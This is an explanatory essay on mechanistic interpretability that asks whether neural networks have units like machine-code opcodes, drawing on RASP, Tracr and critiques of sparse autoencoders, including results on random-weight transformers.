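# Representations or Operations: What Should Count as the Basic Unit of a Neural Network?

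## What an opcode does, and what a neural network has in its place

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose the network's overall layout and training procedure, but training, rather than a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine those outputs. Researchers often compare working out what the numbers do to reverse engineering, which means taking apart a finished engine or piece of software without its design documents. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, divide the work into three steps: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The second and third steps depend on having the right parts. For software, the processor's manufacturer publishes a list of the parts, but no such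 list exists for a neural network, and researchers disagree about what its parts are.

### Machine code, byte by byte

A processor runs machine code, which is a sequence of bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and programmers write it as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF. The bytes form instructions, each of which performs one small step, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another. The opcode (short for operation code) is the part of an instruction that specifies which operation to perform. The operands specify what the operation acts on, which can be a register (one of a few storage slots inside the processor), an address in memory, or a constant.

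On an Intel processor in 32-bit mode, the five bytes 05 07 00 00 00 add 7 to the register EAX. The first byte is the opcode, which specifies the operation, and the other four hold the constant. Anyone can check this against the opcode map in Intel's developer's manual, a grid in which the opcode's first digit gives the row and its second digit gives the column. Row 0, column 5 holds the entry ADD with the operand codes "rAX, Iz". At this operand size, rAX stands for EAX, and Iz stands for a four-byte constant that follows the opcode. Intel processors store such constants with the lowest byte first, so 07 00 00 00 is 7.

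The byte 05 also fixes one of the operands, since this form of addition always works on EAX. Intel's processors have several opcodes for adding, which differ in where the numbers come from. In the manual's example 03 05 00 00 00 00, which adds a number from memory to EAX, the opcode is 03, and the 05 only describes the operands. A byte's meaning therefore depends on its position. Decoding the earlier example one byte late, at 07, would give an instruction that loads a register called ES, then one that adds a byte to memory, and neither is in the program. With the right starting point and processor mode, the bytes have exactly one reading.

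A processor's instruction set is the documented list of all the operations it can perform, with their encodings. Intel publishes its list as the second volume of the manual. A disassembler does the lookup above for a whole file and lists the operations by name, with their operands. Intel also offers a library that does this decoding.

What the listing lacks is any account of what the numbers stand for. Here is a fragment of the kind a disassembler produces:

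| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8B 45 FC | MOV EAX, [EBP−4] | Copy a number from a slot in memory into EAX |
| 05 07 00 00 00 | ADD EAX, 7 | Add 7 to it |
| 89 45 FC | MOV [EBP−4], EAX | Copy the result back into the same slot |

A reverse engineer can look up exactly what each operation does in the manual, but has to infer what the variables mean. The number in the slot could be a date that the program moves forward by a week, or a score that has just gone up by seven points. The programmer probably gave it a name, but the processor doesn't use names and the compiler usually drops them. The reverse engineer therefore looks at where the number came from and where it goes next. If a later instruction passes it to a routine that prints calendar dates, it is probably a date.

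### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of stages, its layers. Two kinds of number take part. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training has fixed; they stay the same whatever the input. The activations are the numbers that the network computes at its layers while it processes one particular input, and they change with every input. A simple layer computes

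$$a = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations coming in, $W$ is a grid (a matrix) of weights, $b$ is a further list of weights, and $a$ is the list of activations going out. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, a fixed rule that the layer applies to each entry separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number by zero. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one neuron.

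Most language models, including those behind chatbots, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts out encoding only the token itself. Each later layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

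Two types of layer add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinearity, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Even a small model of this kind is large compared with a program listing that a person might read. The four-layer model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 67 million parameters.

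A feature is a quantity or property that a network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, so the further the activation vector points along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In the simplest case, each feature would have its own neuron, with one for cars and another for cats. But Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who looked at single neurons found that many respond to several unrelated things.

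The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a layer with three neurons. Three features can each have their own neuron, at right angles to one another, but a fourth cannot be at right angles to all three. The most even arrangement of four directions points them at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a feature present at strength 1 also registers as −1/3 along each of the other three directions. If only one feature is active, a ReLU can remove this interference by cutting the negative readings to zero. If two are active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to 2/3. Superposition therefore does little harm as long as features are rarely active. Many properties of text are rare in this way, since most sentences have nothing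 to do with any given topic.

### Olah's table

The comparison with machine code has a well-known statement. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, set it out in June 2022, in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. His starting point is a difficulty that programs and networks share. Both accept far more possible inputs than anyone could try one by one. A programmer can understand a program anyway, because its code is a finite description of what it does on all of them. The weights are a finite description of a network, so in principle somebody could read them too. Olah lists these correspondences:

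| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation, or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The table has a row for variables but, oddly, none for operations, even though Olah writes in the same note that understanding a program requires understanding both. His example is the statement y = x + 5, which a reader can't make much sense of without knowing what x and y are, and that ultimately comes from how the program uses them. Following earlier work by Voss and colleagues, he suggests thinking of parameters as binary instructions, each describing how earlier activations affect later ones, and these could fill the missing row. Taken literally,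 this gives the small model above 67 million instructions, all of the form "multiply this activation by a certain number and add it to that sum".

Olah concluded that finding the variables is arguably the central task, since a weight means little to someone who does not know what it connects. Much of the field has pursued that task. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a model that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name the entries, which gives them a list of quantities that the network seems to represent.

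A disassembler recovers a program's operations, from which its variables can be inferred, whereas SAEs give researchers the variables, or something like them, and leave the operations to be found. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the limitations of SAEs, which decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, "but not the mechanisms themselves". Researchers need a further method to find out how a network computes a feature. *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes one that replaces an MLP with a linear approximation that holds near a given input, then traces the feature back to earlier components. Bushnaq and colleagues judge that the field has learned a good deal about representations and much less about how the weights and nonlinearities compute on them.

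Why not begin with the operations, as a disassembler does? The obstacle is that weights have no unique reading. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which treats the information in the activations and the mechanisms in the weights as two complementary objects, points out that a weight matrix generally splits into pieces in many ways, and that the weights alone do not settle which pieces the model uses. A tiny case makes this concrete. The matrix

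$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

leaves every two-dimensional vector as it was. One can write it as the sum of a piece that passes on the horizontal part of the vector and a piece that passes on the vertical part. One can equally write it as a piece for one diagonal plus a piece for the other. Both sums are exact, and nothing in the four numbers favours either. Five bytes of machine code would be just as ambiguous without the manual.

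### The five jobs of an opcode

It is unclear what would disprove the claim that some unit is "like an opcode". Opcodes do five separate jobs, and a proposed unit of a neural network might do some of them but not others.

1. An opcode names what is done, not what is stored. The byte 05 means "add" whether EAX holds a date or a score. A network unit with the label "this text is in French" names a stored quantity. A unit with the label "copy the subject's gender to the position of the pronoun" names an operation, if the label is right.

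2. It comes from a closed list. Intel's one-byte map has 256 cells, some of which lead on to further maps for longer opcodes, and the manual tells programmers not to use the blank ones. The list does grow, but by publication: Intel issues a separate document on instructions planned for future processors. The corresponding worry about a network is that the inventory might depend on the researcher. If a larger dictionary or a second training run gives a different set of units, nobody has yet found a list.

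3. It means the same in every program. Here the manual itself requires a small qualification, because the bytes 40 to 4F add or subtract 1 from a register in 32-bit mode and serve as prefixes to other instructions in 64-bit mode. Within one mode the meaning is constant. Since a program corresponds to a set of weights in Olah's table, the strict counterpart is a unit that turns up with the same meaning in different networks. A weaker demand, which a unit has to meet before the strict one is worth asking about, is that it mean the same on every input to a single network.

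4. Together with the operands, the instructions make up the whole program, with nothing left over. Every byte of the code belongs to some instruction. (A program file also contains plain data, such as text to display, but that is not code.) A reader of a complete listing can be sure that no further operation hides in the part that the disassembler failed to name, because there is no such part. For a network, the question is how much of its computation falls outside the named units, and whether the remainder is small noise or holds something that matters.

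5. Run in order, the instructions determine the result. Given the starting contents of the registers and memory and whatever input arrives, a patient person with the listing and a pencil could step through it and get what the processor gets. The order in a network is mostly the order of its layers, since much of the work inside a layer happens in parallel. The demand on a set of units is that their described operations, carried out layer by layer, give the network's output, and do so by the steps that the network takes. A different program can print the same answer, and its listing would be no guide to what the original does once the input changes.

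## Whether the architecture is already the instruction set

One reply to all this is that neural networks do have a manual, because the engineers who chose the architecture also chose its operations. The argument goes like this:

1. A network's architecture consists of a few operations with published definitions: matrix multiplication, addition, a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, and the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
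2. Every forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output, is a list of these operations in a fixed order.
3. The list covers the whole computation, with nothing left over.
4. So researchers already know the network's opcodes.

Documented sets of neural network operations already exist. ONNX is an open format for moving trained models between programs, and its specification defines a set of operators. Once the maintainers publish an operator as stable, later versions must not change its meaning. An ONNX model is a list of operator calls, sorted so that each call comes after those whose results it uses. OpenXLA's *StableHLO* is a similar set of operations that connects the frameworks used to build networks to the compilers that produce machine code.

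Tools somewhat like disassemblers exist for neural networks. To run a network on a phone or another small device, engineers often compile it into an ordinary executable file, which hides the operators and the weights. Liu, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, presented a tool that recovers the operator types, the connections between them and nearly identical weights from such a file. Recompiling the result gives a program that behaves like the original. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested their own later tool on 88 files with full-precision weights. It identified the operator type correctly in 99.22% of cases for one compiler and 97.62% for another. The researchers are concerned that attackers could steal models this way, since theft only requires a copy that runs.

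All three premises hold, apart from small differences in rounding between machines. The operators do the five jobs of an opcode better than anything researchers have learned from data. But the argument's conclusion is not very useful, as the example of a two-input network shows.

### Two networks, one listing

Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad y=w_1h_1+w_2h_2.$$

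| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ with weights (0, 1) | $y$ with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the second is active only when both inputs are on. The network computes AND with output weights (0, 1), XOR (1 when exactly one input is on) with (1, −2), and OR with (1, −1). The output $y$ is 0 when neither input is on, $w_1$ when one is, and $2w_1+w_2$ when both are, so the two weights are enough to produce any function that treats the inputs alike and is 0 when both are off.

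The list of operations is the same every time: multiply by a matrix, add a constant, apply the ReLU, multiply by a matrix. A perfect decompiler would return the same list for AND and XOR, along with two numbers that differ. Training a large language model also changes the weights but not the operations, so a model that writes good French has the same list as the randomly initialized model it started from.

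If the architecture is the instruction set, the weights are operands. They have that role in the example program in OpenXLA's specification, a small image classifier that takes an image, a table of weights and a bias (a list of constants to add) as inputs. Its multiplication step has two operands, the flattened image and the weights. In ordinary software, programmers determine what a program does mostly by choosing instructions and their order, and a constant such as the 7 in "add 7" usually fills in a detail. In a neural network, the order of operations is fixed before training, and everything the network learns is stored in its weights and biases.

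### Weights as instructions

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) took the other view in *Visualizing Weights*, comparing the weights to "the compiled assembly instructions" of a program. Olah extended this comparison in his table a year later.

The operand reading and the instruction reading can both be right. A Python interpreter is a machine-code program, and its disassembly is the same whichever script it runs. The processor handles the script as data, but anybody who wants to know what the computer is doing has to read the script as a program, because a listing of the interpreter won't help. The weights relate to the architecture roughly as the script relates to the interpreter. The operand reading describes exactly what the hardware does, and the instruction reading is right that we have to look at the weights to learn what a particular network is doing.

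The comparison fails in one respect, because a script is written in a language with a documented list of statements and weights are not. Each weight only multiplies an input and adds the result to a sum. The −2 in the XOR network means "but not both" only because the weight on $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is active only when both inputs are on. Groups of weights become readable once researchers know what the neurons at both ends respond to. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Voss and colleagues studied, the weights into one car-detecting neuron roughly pick out windows above wheels.

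A useful vocabulary would contain entries like "look for windows above wheels," which sit one level above the architecture. Software has patterns at that level too. Compilers often multiply a number by eight by shifting its bits three places to the left, and an experienced reverse engineer recognizes this "compiler idiom" as multiplication. Library functions, such as one that measures the length of a piece of text, are larger and have names, and the same ones appear in thousands of programs. Interpretability researchers are looking for something more like these patterns than like opcodes. This lowers expectations somewhat, because nobody publishes a complete list of idioms, different compilers use different ones, and plenty of code matches none. Patterns may recur across networks as well. *Zoom In* (2020), an early article in the same series as *Visualizing Weights*, defined a circuit as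 a set of features and the weights that connect them, and proposed that analogous circuits form in different models.

### A vocabulary that people designed

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a handwritten vocabulary of this kind for transformers, a small programming language called RASP whose programs work on whole sequences at once. Its elementwise operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. `select` compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` then averages, for each position, the values at the positions marked for it. Together, these two operations do roughly what an attention head does.

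A three-line RASP program can compute, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "x a c x", the first line marks the x's, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and everything before it. The third averages the marks over the selection, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that does. It translates RASP into an intermediate form, which they call their assembly language, and then into weights. For the program above, it builds a transformer with 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the marks and the fraction. The model has four layers, two of which do nothing, because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting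 with attention. The weights of a model like this are literally a compiled program, and the person who ran the compiler has the source.

Tracr also has what looks very much like an idiom. RASP has a step that counts the positions a selection has marked. Attention can only average, so Tracr builds this step from two layers. An attention head spreads its weight evenly over the $w$ marked positions and a special token at the start of the text. It reads 1 from the start token and 0 from the others, so its output is $x = 1/(1+w)$. The next MLP computes $1/x - 1$, which is $w$. An operator listing would show an average followed by a nonlinear function, but someone who knows the trick would recognize it as a count.

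A vocabulary above the architecture can exist, but the early evidence on whether trained networks use RASP's was mostly discouraging. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each the number of layers and heads that the RASP program called for. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the researchers recorded a full match between the learned attention patterns and the program's for only one task, counting tokens in a text with a start marker. On sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program needed did about as well, apparently by counting how often each of a limited set of tokens occurred. When they also penalised departures from the program's attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned patterns similar to the program's and still scored above 99%. The architecture can therefore accommodate the RASP solution, but ordinary training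 often produces a different one.

Lindner and colleagues took a compiled sorting model and trained a single matrix to compress its activations into fewer dimensions. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but the layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compressed model apparently stored each token's target position as one number, whereas the program uses a separate slot for every possible position. Compiled weights also generally look unlike trained ones, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a translation step to make the weights of Tracr models resemble those learned by gradient descent.

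The best evidence in RASP's favour comes from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which extracts programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. It shows that a common type of transformer can be rewritten exactly in the paper's dialect of RASP, provided that its normalisation steps behave like fixed linear maps. The exact program is usually too long to be useful. For a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. Removing as much as possible without changing the output much left three lines. For a one-layer network trained on the same task, the program shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

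In a set of simple formal languages, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 where networks could handle longer inputs than they had trained on, and for none of the other three. I think this is good evidence that some small trained networks implement short RASP-like programs, though a program counted as a success even if it disagreed with the network on up to 10% of inputs. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but leave open whether one might contain such programs for particular tasks.

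RASP is not the only candidate. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses a different language, PSL, modelled on the systems of if-then rules that some psychologists use to describe thinking. PSL also compiles into transformers, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which of the two languages describes a given trained network.

### Listing and trace

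A disassembler gives a static listing of all the code in a file. A debugger can record an execution trace, the instructions that the processor carried out on one run. The two differ because programs branch. If a program checks a password, a run with the wrong password never reaches the code that requires the correct one.

A network has almost no branches at the level of operators. Li and colleagues' tool can run the compiled file on any trivial input of the right shape because every input exercises the entire model. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since they skip some blocks of weights on each token. Activations reintroduce branching, since a ReLU that outputs zero makes the weights after it irrelevant for that input. In the XOR network, $h_2$ is zero on three of the four inputs, so the −2 has no effect there. On those inputs, the OR network, which has −1 in place of the −2, computes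 the same numbers at every step. Someone with traces from only those three inputs could not tell XOR from OR, but the static listing shows the difference.

Multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and ignoring the ReLUs can give a misleading picture of what a network does. In the XOR network, the path from $a$ through $h_1$ contributes 1 and the path through $h_2$ contributes −2, for a total of −1, so switching $a$ on should lower the output by 1. It does when $b$ is on, but when $b$ is off, it raises the output by 1. Voss and colleagues ran into the same problem in InceptionV1, where some neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. The multiplied weights from certain earlier neurons cancel, as if those neurons had no influence, although they strongly excite or inhibit the boundary detector depending on the image.

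Most of the learned methods produce something closer to a trace of what the network does on a particular input. A sparse autoencoder gives the few dictionary entries active on each input. Newer methods that split the weights into pieces likewise estimate which pieces the network needs for a given input. Huang and colleagues, who argue for describing networks as programs instead, point out that circuits also usually apply to only one input template. To describe how a network copies a string, a circuit needs a separate connection to every position that might hold the next token, while a program covers all of them with one selection rule.

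A learned dictionary is a fixed inventory, like a list of instructions. But researchers usually name its entries by looking at the inputs that activate them, so each name summarizes only the cases they have checked. Someone who had tested the XOR network on every input except (1, 1) would have called it OR.

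## Sparse autoencoder features as names of quantities

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in a larger network, which stays unchanged. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a longer list $z$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z=f(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}.$$

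Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The function $f$ is a ReLU or something similar, which leaves most latents at zero on any given input, so $z$ is a sparse code. Column $j$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_j$ in activation space. The decoder's output is therefore a constant plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. Together, the directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation vector has entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries with 32 times as many.

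Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\right].$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over many inputs. The second adds up the activations of all the latents and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$, so every active latent adds to the loss. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than $x$ has entries could copy $x$ perfectly using any of countless dictionaries, and none would be more informative than the others. Trainers who use the penalty normally fix the length of each $d_j$, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

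An early study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In small transformers, researchers found some latents for DNA sequences and others for legal terminology, naming each latent based on the passages that activate it most.

Every quantity in the loss comes from $x$ or from the SAE itself. If we cut the network just after the layer in question and attached different later layers, the activations at the cut would be the same. The same training run would therefore produce the same SAE, even though the new network might do something entirely different with legal terminology. The original later layers do influence the SAE indirectly, because they helped to shape $x$ when the network was trained. But the SAE is trained only to describe $x$ well, so the label "legal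 terminology" refers to a quantity that is present, not to an operation.

### Four ways to describe the activations and miss the model

That limitation is more serious if the quantities aren't the ones the network works with, and in January 2025 two interpretability researchers argued that they often won't be. They distinguished features of the activations, which describe the activations' statistical structure compactly, from features of the model, which make the network's computation look as simple as possible. Features of the model should give a graph with few connections between features and separate parts for separate jobs. A method that uses only one layer's activations optimises for features of the activations. The researchers' argument rests on four cases in which the two kinds of features differ.

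SAE features can reflect structure in the data that the network ignores. Suppose a network adds the two map coordinates of a truck, and all the trucks in the data are on one winding road. Nothing in the weights reflects the road. An SAE with enough latents could still reconstruct the activations well by learning one latent for each stretch of road, and a researcher could label them correctly, for example as "just before the bridge". These labels would describe where the trucks are on the road rather than what the network computes.

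The usual response in the discussion was that researchers can check whether a latent matters by changing it and watching the output. This check can show that the latent overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the network uses the latent itself. For example, removing the "just before the bridge" latent changes both coordinates, and so in general changes their sum, even though the network has no use for the bridge.

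An SAE's dictionary may also differ from the model's own. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the network's later layers treat it as 100 directions, spaced coarsely in most places and very finely in a few that matter for the task. Both dictionaries would describe the curve well but share few entries. The two researchers report that an SAE trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, finds latents that cover such a curve, which represents a token's position in the text.

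A third case arises when a layer approximates a function with several neurons. The original example was a layer of ten neurons that computes $x^2$, but three are enough to show the problem:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),\quad y=h_1+2h_2+2h_3.$$

| $x$ | $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
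| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output equals $x^2$ at these four points. The rest of the network receives only $y$, so the three neurons affect it only through how far their activations extend along the direction (1, 2, 2). But $h_1$ is never smaller than $h_2$ or $h_3$, so the activations never point in that direction. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) reconstructs every row of the table, and its latents have the sensible labels "$x$ is above 0", "above 1" and "above 2", but none of them is $x^2$.

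In a network this small, a researcher can read the right direction off the output weights. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron, also gives this direction. The two researchers agreed, since both methods use information about what happens after the activations. They expected the problem to be harder in a realistic layer. In their example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function uses ten neurons, so the functions overlap heavily. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional region of activation space, of which perhaps one direction matters, and no weight matrix shows that direction by itself.

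### Ten colours and ten shapes

The remaining case is the one that bears most on operations. A layer may represent two properties of an object that later layers read separately, and an SAE may fuse them. The researchers used red and blue squares and circles. Take ten colours and ten shapes instead, and give each its own direction, all at right angles. The activation vector for a red square is the "red" direction plus the "square" direction, each at strength 1. Two dictionaries rebuild every such vector perfectly:

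| Dictionary | Latents | Active per object | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and one for each shape | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent for each combination | 100 | 1 | $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ |

The last column follows from geometry. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single latent pointing along it needs an activation of 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the loss differs only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the 100 combinations. This is true even if the next layer contains one unit that reads only colour and another that reads only shape. The loss does not penalise dictionary size. The sparser code is also not a shorter message if one knows that each object has exactly one colour and one shape, because picking one item out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, as does picking one out of ten twice.

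SAEs don't always fuse properties in this way, as the researchers acknowledged. If three colours and three shapes are present at once in every combination, a dictionary of combinations needs nine latents to represent them, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes needs only six. Sparsity then favours the separate dictionary, but the network might still be using the combinations. The researchers claim that the sparser description need not be the one the network uses, and that one layer's activations can't show which one it does use.

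The most interesting reply was that an SAE with the 100 colour-shape combinations has found the right features at the wrong granularity. "Red square", "red circle" and the rest cover everything that can be red, so their effects on a later unit add up to the effect of "red". On this view, knowing that the network represents red things and square things matters more than exactly how the SAE divides them up. Any labels are a translation anyway, because the network has no English concepts. The researchers answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations exactly, and every feature is some combination of them, yet nobody thinks that listing the neurons explains a network. If regrouping the latents correctly requires looking at the later computation, then the regrouping, not the SAE, provides the decomposition.

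The reply seems right about quantities but wrong about operations. Suppose the next layer has ten units that each respond to one colour and ten that each respond to one shape. A diagram of the connections has 20 lines with the 20 separate latents, but 200 with the 100 combined latents, because each combined latent connects to one colour unit and one shape unit. A rule that the network applies once, "if red, do this", becomes ten rules, one for each shape, that happen to agree. An opcode should also cover cases nobody has looked at yet, but if no purple star appeared in the SAE's training data, there is no latent for it, and the list of rules omits a case that the network would handle exactly as it handles other purple things.

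The two researchers accepted that none of this is conclusive. Some critics thought the activations of a single layer were still a very good place to start, since they contain all the information available to the later layers. The four cases are possibilities, and experiments are needed to find out how often real SAEs fall into them.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried an extreme version of the question. They trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were random. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

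- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- models in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

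They trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on the residual stream and scored them with a procedure called fuzzing. One language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation of the latent. A language model then receives passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the latent is active on those tokens. The explanation is good if the model can judge this correctly.

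The control scored near chance, as expected. But the random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control, and in the largest model their curves overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations showed broadly the same pattern.

The activations of a language model with random weights are full of interpretable features, even though the model can't write a sentence. The text probably supplies these features. Each token starts out with its own vector, and random layers scramble that vector but preserve information about the token. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "span" or for the full stop, and the label will be true. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider mix of tokens,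 as one would expect if those layers compute more abstract properties. In the random models, the latents mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth.

The main criticism of the scoring is that an average score is weak evidence of whether the latents are interesting, because "active on the word *span*" is the easiest kind of hypothesis for a language model to test. One critic added that trained models have latents that SAEs would not produce on models with random weights, such as a latent that tracks position in the text. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on one-layer transformers, however, automated scores did separate trained from random weights, and other researchers found that SAEs extract far more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Trained language models also have single-word latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*,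 an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, finds them mostly in the first layer.

Heap and colleagues argue that average scores are poor evidence that SAEs learn anything from trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. Their result complicates the comparison with opcodes, because the labels from the random networks correctly named quantities that were present in networks that had learned no operations. A correct label is therefore not evidence that a network has learned an operation.

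Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to, at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more. On activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, such constrained SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability.

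The third version restricts the decoder less than it might seem to, because a direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a target unrelated to that starting point. The decoder with fixed random directions is the more striking control. With tens of thousands of them, even random directions can add up to roughly the vector being reconstructed.

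The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design found 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the common ones. In one respect, this test is easier for SAEs than a language model would be, because the data really was a sparse sum of fixed directions. A later experiment,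 on a network whose computing units were known, is a better test of whether the latents match the mechanism, and it belongs with the discussion of transcoders.

### Whether a complete catalogue would be an explanation

Better training might fix some of these failures. In a 2024 essay, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on SAEs raised a more basic doubt about what the researcher called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network does all its work on quantities stored as linear directions, and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The researcher accepted that networks store many interesting things as directions, but noted that the success of SAEs supports only this weaker claim.

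Suppose an SAE finds a latent that is active on Arabic text. Saying that the network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" identifies where the network keeps the result, but not how it gets there. The network might simply detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, and these very different mechanisms would have the same label. Nor can every feature's work consist only of activating another feature, since the chain has to end at some point in a mechanism that does something else.

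Some quantities also make no sense apart from the mechanism that uses them. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the counter equals seven would have trouble naming it. The essay also describes latents in small Pythia models that seemed to carry the number of a noun, singular or plural, in sentences with relative clauses. Many seemed to represent something more specific when judged by the passages that activated them most. Only someone who already knew the circuit that processed these sentences could see the latents' role in it.

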